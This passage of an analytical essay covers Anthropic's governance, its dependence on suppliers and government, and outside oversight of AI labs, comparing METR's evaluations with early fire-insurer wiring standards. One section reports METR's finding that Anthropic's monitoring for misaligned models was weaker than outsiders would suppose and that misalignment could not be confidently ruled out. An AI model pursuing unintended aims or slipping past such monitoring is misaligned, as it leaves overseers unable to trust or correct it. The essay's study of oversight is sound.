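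The economist Simon Johnson worries more about the companies. He estimated in an interview for *Tech's Winner-Take-All Trap* (Edwards, 2025) that the United States accounts for 95 per cent of the world's spending on AI development, excluding China, whose spending is unknown. He said that a very small number of people were setting the direction of the technology and could use it to weaken the institutions that made their success possible. A lab would gain most by pulling far ahead of the others, because a government with only one possible supplier would have to be much more careful about threatening it. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic partly because he had other vendors. More chip makers and plentiful electricity would also help the labs by making them less dependent on any one supplier.

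Suppliers would do best if computing power stayed scarce while models became interchangeable. Chip makers already keep a large share of the industry's profit, and cheap open-weight models from China make it harder for labs to charge more. If a lab then couldn't pay for the computing power it had ordered, a supplier could demand a larger stake in it or buy it outright. Google is in the strongest position because it has its own chips, cloud and models, and a stake in a competitor. But suppliers also depend on the labs' growth. They have built data centres for a few very large customers, and the fall in chip makers' shares reflected doubts that those customers would keep spending. If Anthropic collapsed, Amazon would lose both its investment and one of its largest customers, so it would probably renegotiate Anthropic's contract rather than let that happen.

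## What the theories advise for institutions during AI development

Anthropic's founders set out to make AI safer by starting a lab rather than working from a university, a government agency or a charity. They now depend on suppliers, investors and officials who may not share their aims. Whether that was a good choice depends partly on which explanation of dominance is right. Few of the theorists have written advice for AI labs, so the table applies their reasoning to three kinds of institution.

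| If this explanation is right | A frontier lab should | A government should | An outside safety organisation should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading sectors | Build the best model first, then the next one | Back its best labs and guard their methods | Get its people into the leading lab |
| Diffusion | Make its models cheap and easy to adapt | Train large numbers of people to apply AI | Train engineers and inspectors for ordinary industries |
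| Coevolution | Help to create courses, standards and laws | Fund support that newcomers can use too | Supply tests and trained staff that the industry comes to rely on |
| Complementary assets | Secure chips, power and loyal customers | Stop any one firm from controlling a scarce asset | Control something labs need, such as a trusted safety approval |
| Lock-in | Win users early | Make switching easy before one product dominates | Spread safe practices before habits form |
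| Political power | Stay on good terms with whoever grants permission | Keep the ability to refuse | Seek legal powers that a lab can't take away |

The theories disagree most about where a safety organisation should put its people and money. Leading-sector theory favours sending the best researchers to the lab that is ahead, while diffusion theory favours training people to check AI systems in hospitals, banks and power companies, where most of the effects will occur. The better choice depends largely on how long a lead lasts. If competitors keep catching up within five months, as Zhipu did, one careful leader protects the world for only that long, and shared tests and trained inspectors are more useful. If a lead keeps growing because AI speeds up AI research, a few people inside the leading company could matter more than all the inspectors.

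Governments face a similar choice. A government that guards its labs' methods will probably turn away foreign students and discourage publication, which slows the spread of skills. Under Teece's theory, the interests of labs and governments also conflict, because a lab should buy up the scarce assets that a government should keep any single company from controlling.

### Influencing an industry by leading it

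Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the company's strategy a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a successful lab with good safety practices puts pressure on other labs to match them. Competitors can copy the safety methods the lab publishes, and they also compete with it for staff. When recruits tell Amodei they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

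Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over its competitors but also speeds up the whole field. If the spread of good practice cut the risk of disaster by 20 per cent and the extra speed raised the remaining risk by 25 per cent, the two effects would cancel out (0.80 × 1.25 = 1). Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei's account of recruits is only his own recollection, but it is plausible because labs compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. The pressure probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice, since a competitor can publish a risk report more easily than it can postpone a model.

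Leading also gives a lab commercial reasons to do what it warns against. Mowshowitz interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have its AI improve its AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' votes

Control of Anthropic rests on two unusual shares. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one and uses it to elect a majority of the board. In the filing, Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested experts who help it balance profit against its mission, as the law requires of a public benefit corporation. The seven co-founders hold the other share through a jointly owned company. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders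 would therefore win even if every public shareholder opposed them. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but this would not weaken their control. That control ends only after the jointly owned company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

These shares protect Anthropic's aims from ordinary investors, but it is less clear whether the trust could restrain the founders. Just before the share sale, the trust could choose four of the seven directors, but one of those seats was vacant (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). If the trust's three directors had voted against the other three, the chief executive would have broken the tie. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. For now, Anthropic's commitment to safety therefore depends mostly on what seven people want.

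### Supporters who don't need votes

Neither share protects Anthropic if a supporter withdraws something Anthropic needs. Some of its suppliers now own more of the company. On November 20, Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion of stock, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Google bought about $10 billion, and the financing Anthropic could request from Google fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. That exchange made Anthropic a little more secure, because Google had attached conditions to the financing but can't take back the cash it paid for the stock.

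Permission to operate is harder to secure in advance. In mid-2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from its two most capable models. Within hours Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer (Weyl, Evans and White, *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*). Control of the board did not prevent the shutdown.

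Anthropic's record under this kind of pressure is mixed. It kept its two limits on military use when the Pentagon's ban threatened to cost it billions of dollars. But in February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. This is one of the main complaints in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised and published on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories say that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of using its reputation for safety to gain money and power. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the center also objects that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage and has lobbied to weaken safety bills.

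More than 1,000 people signed within a week. They include AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible, so they can't agree on what Anthropic should do instead. Amodei would answer the charge of racing by saying that others would build the technology anyway, with less care. The broken commitment is harder to defend, because a race to the top works only if the leader keeps its practices when they become expensive.

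### The training delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions) and to protect its weights from theft. No incident had prompted the decision. American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could use up much of a lead. The delay also went further than investors had reason to expect. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had understood the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did.

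Anthropic could afford the delay more easily than most labs because it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sale. A lab short of cash and with cloud bills to pay would find the same decision much harder.

The delay probably had little effect on the rest of the world. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of its length. The estimate depends on a model full of guesses, but a small effect makes sense because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and other labs did not stop.

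Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. No American lab could do that alone without falling behind Chinese labs, so he wants an early pause and an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside every lab, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Both want rules that bind Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic.

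### How fire insurers shaped electric wiring

An organisation can also influence a technology without producing it. Electric lighting spread through American mills and cities in the 1880s, before there were agreed standards for safe wiring. By one insurer's count, electricity started fires in 23 of 65 New England textile mills within six months. Insurers had to pay for such fires, so they wrote safety rules and charged lower premiums for buildings that followed them. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters issued some of these rules in 1881.

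Suppose an insurer charges a badly wired mill $1,000 a year and expects to pay out $800 a year in claims. If better wiring halves the expected claims to $400, the insurer can cut the premium to $600 and still keep $200. The mill's owner saves $400 a year, so wiring that costs an extra $1,200 pays for itself in three years, and even an owner who doesn't care about safety has a reason to install it.

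Insurers could offer such discounts only if they could tell good equipment from bad. In 1893 they sent an electrical engineer, William Merrill, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago world's fair. The next year he used their money to open a small testing laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories. By 1895 the country had five competing wiring codes. Insurers, engineers and electrical companies merged them into a national code in 1897, and in 1898 Merrill's laboratory published a list of approved fittings. The list came 17 years after New York's rules, and cities took even longer to write the code into law.

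Merrill's laboratory fits Pfeffer and Salancik's criteria for power well. Few owners could do without fire insurance, since mortgage lenders commonly required it. Insurers set rates together through local boards, so an owner could not easily find an insurer that ignored the code. A manufacturer whose fittings failed the laboratory's tests therefore lost customers. Insurers also had good reason to want strict tests, because they paid when an approved product caught fire.

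Their influence extended only to the losses they paid for. Overhead wires in New York killed people without burning buildings, and electric companies went to court to stop the city from removing the wires. The city cut down dangerous wires only after a series of deaths in 1889 angered the public, and much of New York relied on gas and candles for light that New Year.

The laboratory affected what both General Electric and Westinghouse could sell, though it did not decide which of them would dominate the industry. For an organisation that cares about safety, this influence may be more useful than owning one of the companies.

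### METR's position at Anthropic

METR, the non-profit that measured Anthropic's research speed, is trying to do something similar for AI. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing.

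The three reviewers thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do much harm. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The reviewers could not demand more records, order better monitoring or hold back a model.

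METR has had some influence anyway. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that an earlier report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version in response. METR's access has also improved. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff could use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team from October 15. The report adds that Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. Anthropic could still redact confidential facts from METR's November review, but METR could tell readers about the redactions.

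| | Underwriters Laboratories, around 1900 | METR, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses money if the verdict is wrong | Insurers | Nobody in particular |
| What follows a bad verdict | Customers pay more for insurance | Bad publicity |
| How often the danger occurs | Often enough to count | No catastrophe so far |
| Who can end the arrangement | Insurers | Anthropic |

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many friends at AI companies, some of whose employees work in the same research centre. METR's willingness to publish unwelcome verdicts is a fair reply to the worry about friends. The essay also objects that Anthropic can revoke all of METR's authority, which is harder to answer. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors represent agencies that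 can punish a bank.

METR would have more power if an institution that labs need began to rely on its evaluations. An insurer would be the closest parallel, but it would struggle to price coverage for a catastrophe that has never happened. A large customer could require a good review in its contracts, but this would work only while labs needed that customer. A law requiring every lab to admit evaluators would be stronger, and labs have already begun to draft such laws.

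### The leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would not have required evaluators to hold a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this variation on the Frontier Act was stronger than the original in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than no new law, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic admitted that its wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

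The rule on evaluators matters because AI labs that could choose any evaluator would have a reason to choose a lenient one if nobody else had money at stake. Merrill's laboratory needed no licence, but insurers had money at stake and decided whose approval counted. The standard for blocking a model looks too high. METR's reviewers had more information than most outsiders and still could not confidently rule out misalignment. A government with the same evidence would find it very hard to prove that disaster was imminent.

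Dominant firms have often used real expertise to argue for rules that favor them, as German dye makers did with patents. After the deaths in New York, Thomas Edison argued for a ban on alternating current, which only his competitors sold. He also opposed burying the wires, although overhead high-voltage wires were dangerous whether they carried alternating or direct current. Edison knew more about electricity than almost any legislator, so it was harder for legislators to tell whether his arguments reflected his knowledge or his business interests.

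Congress can't ignore the labs, because the government has few people who can test the best models. It could hire more such people and insist that labs make their proposals in public. Starting in 1969, the engineers who built the early internet circulated their technical proposals as open requests for comments. Weyl and colleagues consider this practice as important as the technology.

Legislators can also ask how each part of a proposal would help or hurt the company behind it. Amodei's speed limit would restrict Anthropic's own plan to have AI improve AI, so simple self-interest explains it poorly, although the limit could also stop a competitor from overtaking Anthropic. Replacing many state laws with one federal law would save Anthropic trouble, so that proposal deserves more suspicion.

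### Whether to act early or wait

Electrical insurers had years to learn from fires before they agreed on a national code, but institutions may not have that long with AI. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* contrasts slow political institutions with AI, which went in four years from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Hyperdimensional's *The Future and Its Friends* adds that institutions become harder to change as societies grow richer, because people have more to lose. If labs keep growing, they will also have more money to spend on lobbying, and early leads in a market can become hard to reverse.

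Early rules can be wrong, like the British law of 1882 that discouraged investment in electricity. Suppose a legislature has a 50 per cent chance of choosing the right rule today. If it waits two years, it will know which rule is right, but labs may by then be strong enough to block it. If an early mistake can't be corrected, waiting is better only if the chance of being blocked is below 50 per cent. If the legislature has a 60 per cent chance of correcting a mistake later, acting today leads to the right rule 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80 per cent of the time, so waiting is better only if the chance of being blocked is below 20 per cent.

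The case for acting early is therefore strongest for rules that are easy to revise and for those that will be useful whatever AI turns out to do. Detailed technical standards are a poor choice for a permanent law, since nobody yet knows which tests predict dangerous behaviour. The wiring code has lasted since 1897 partly because engineers keep rewriting it. Evaluators will need trained staff and access to labs under almost any rules, and the staff take years to find. A lab that still has close competitors is also less able to refuse evaluators access than one that has pulled far ahead.
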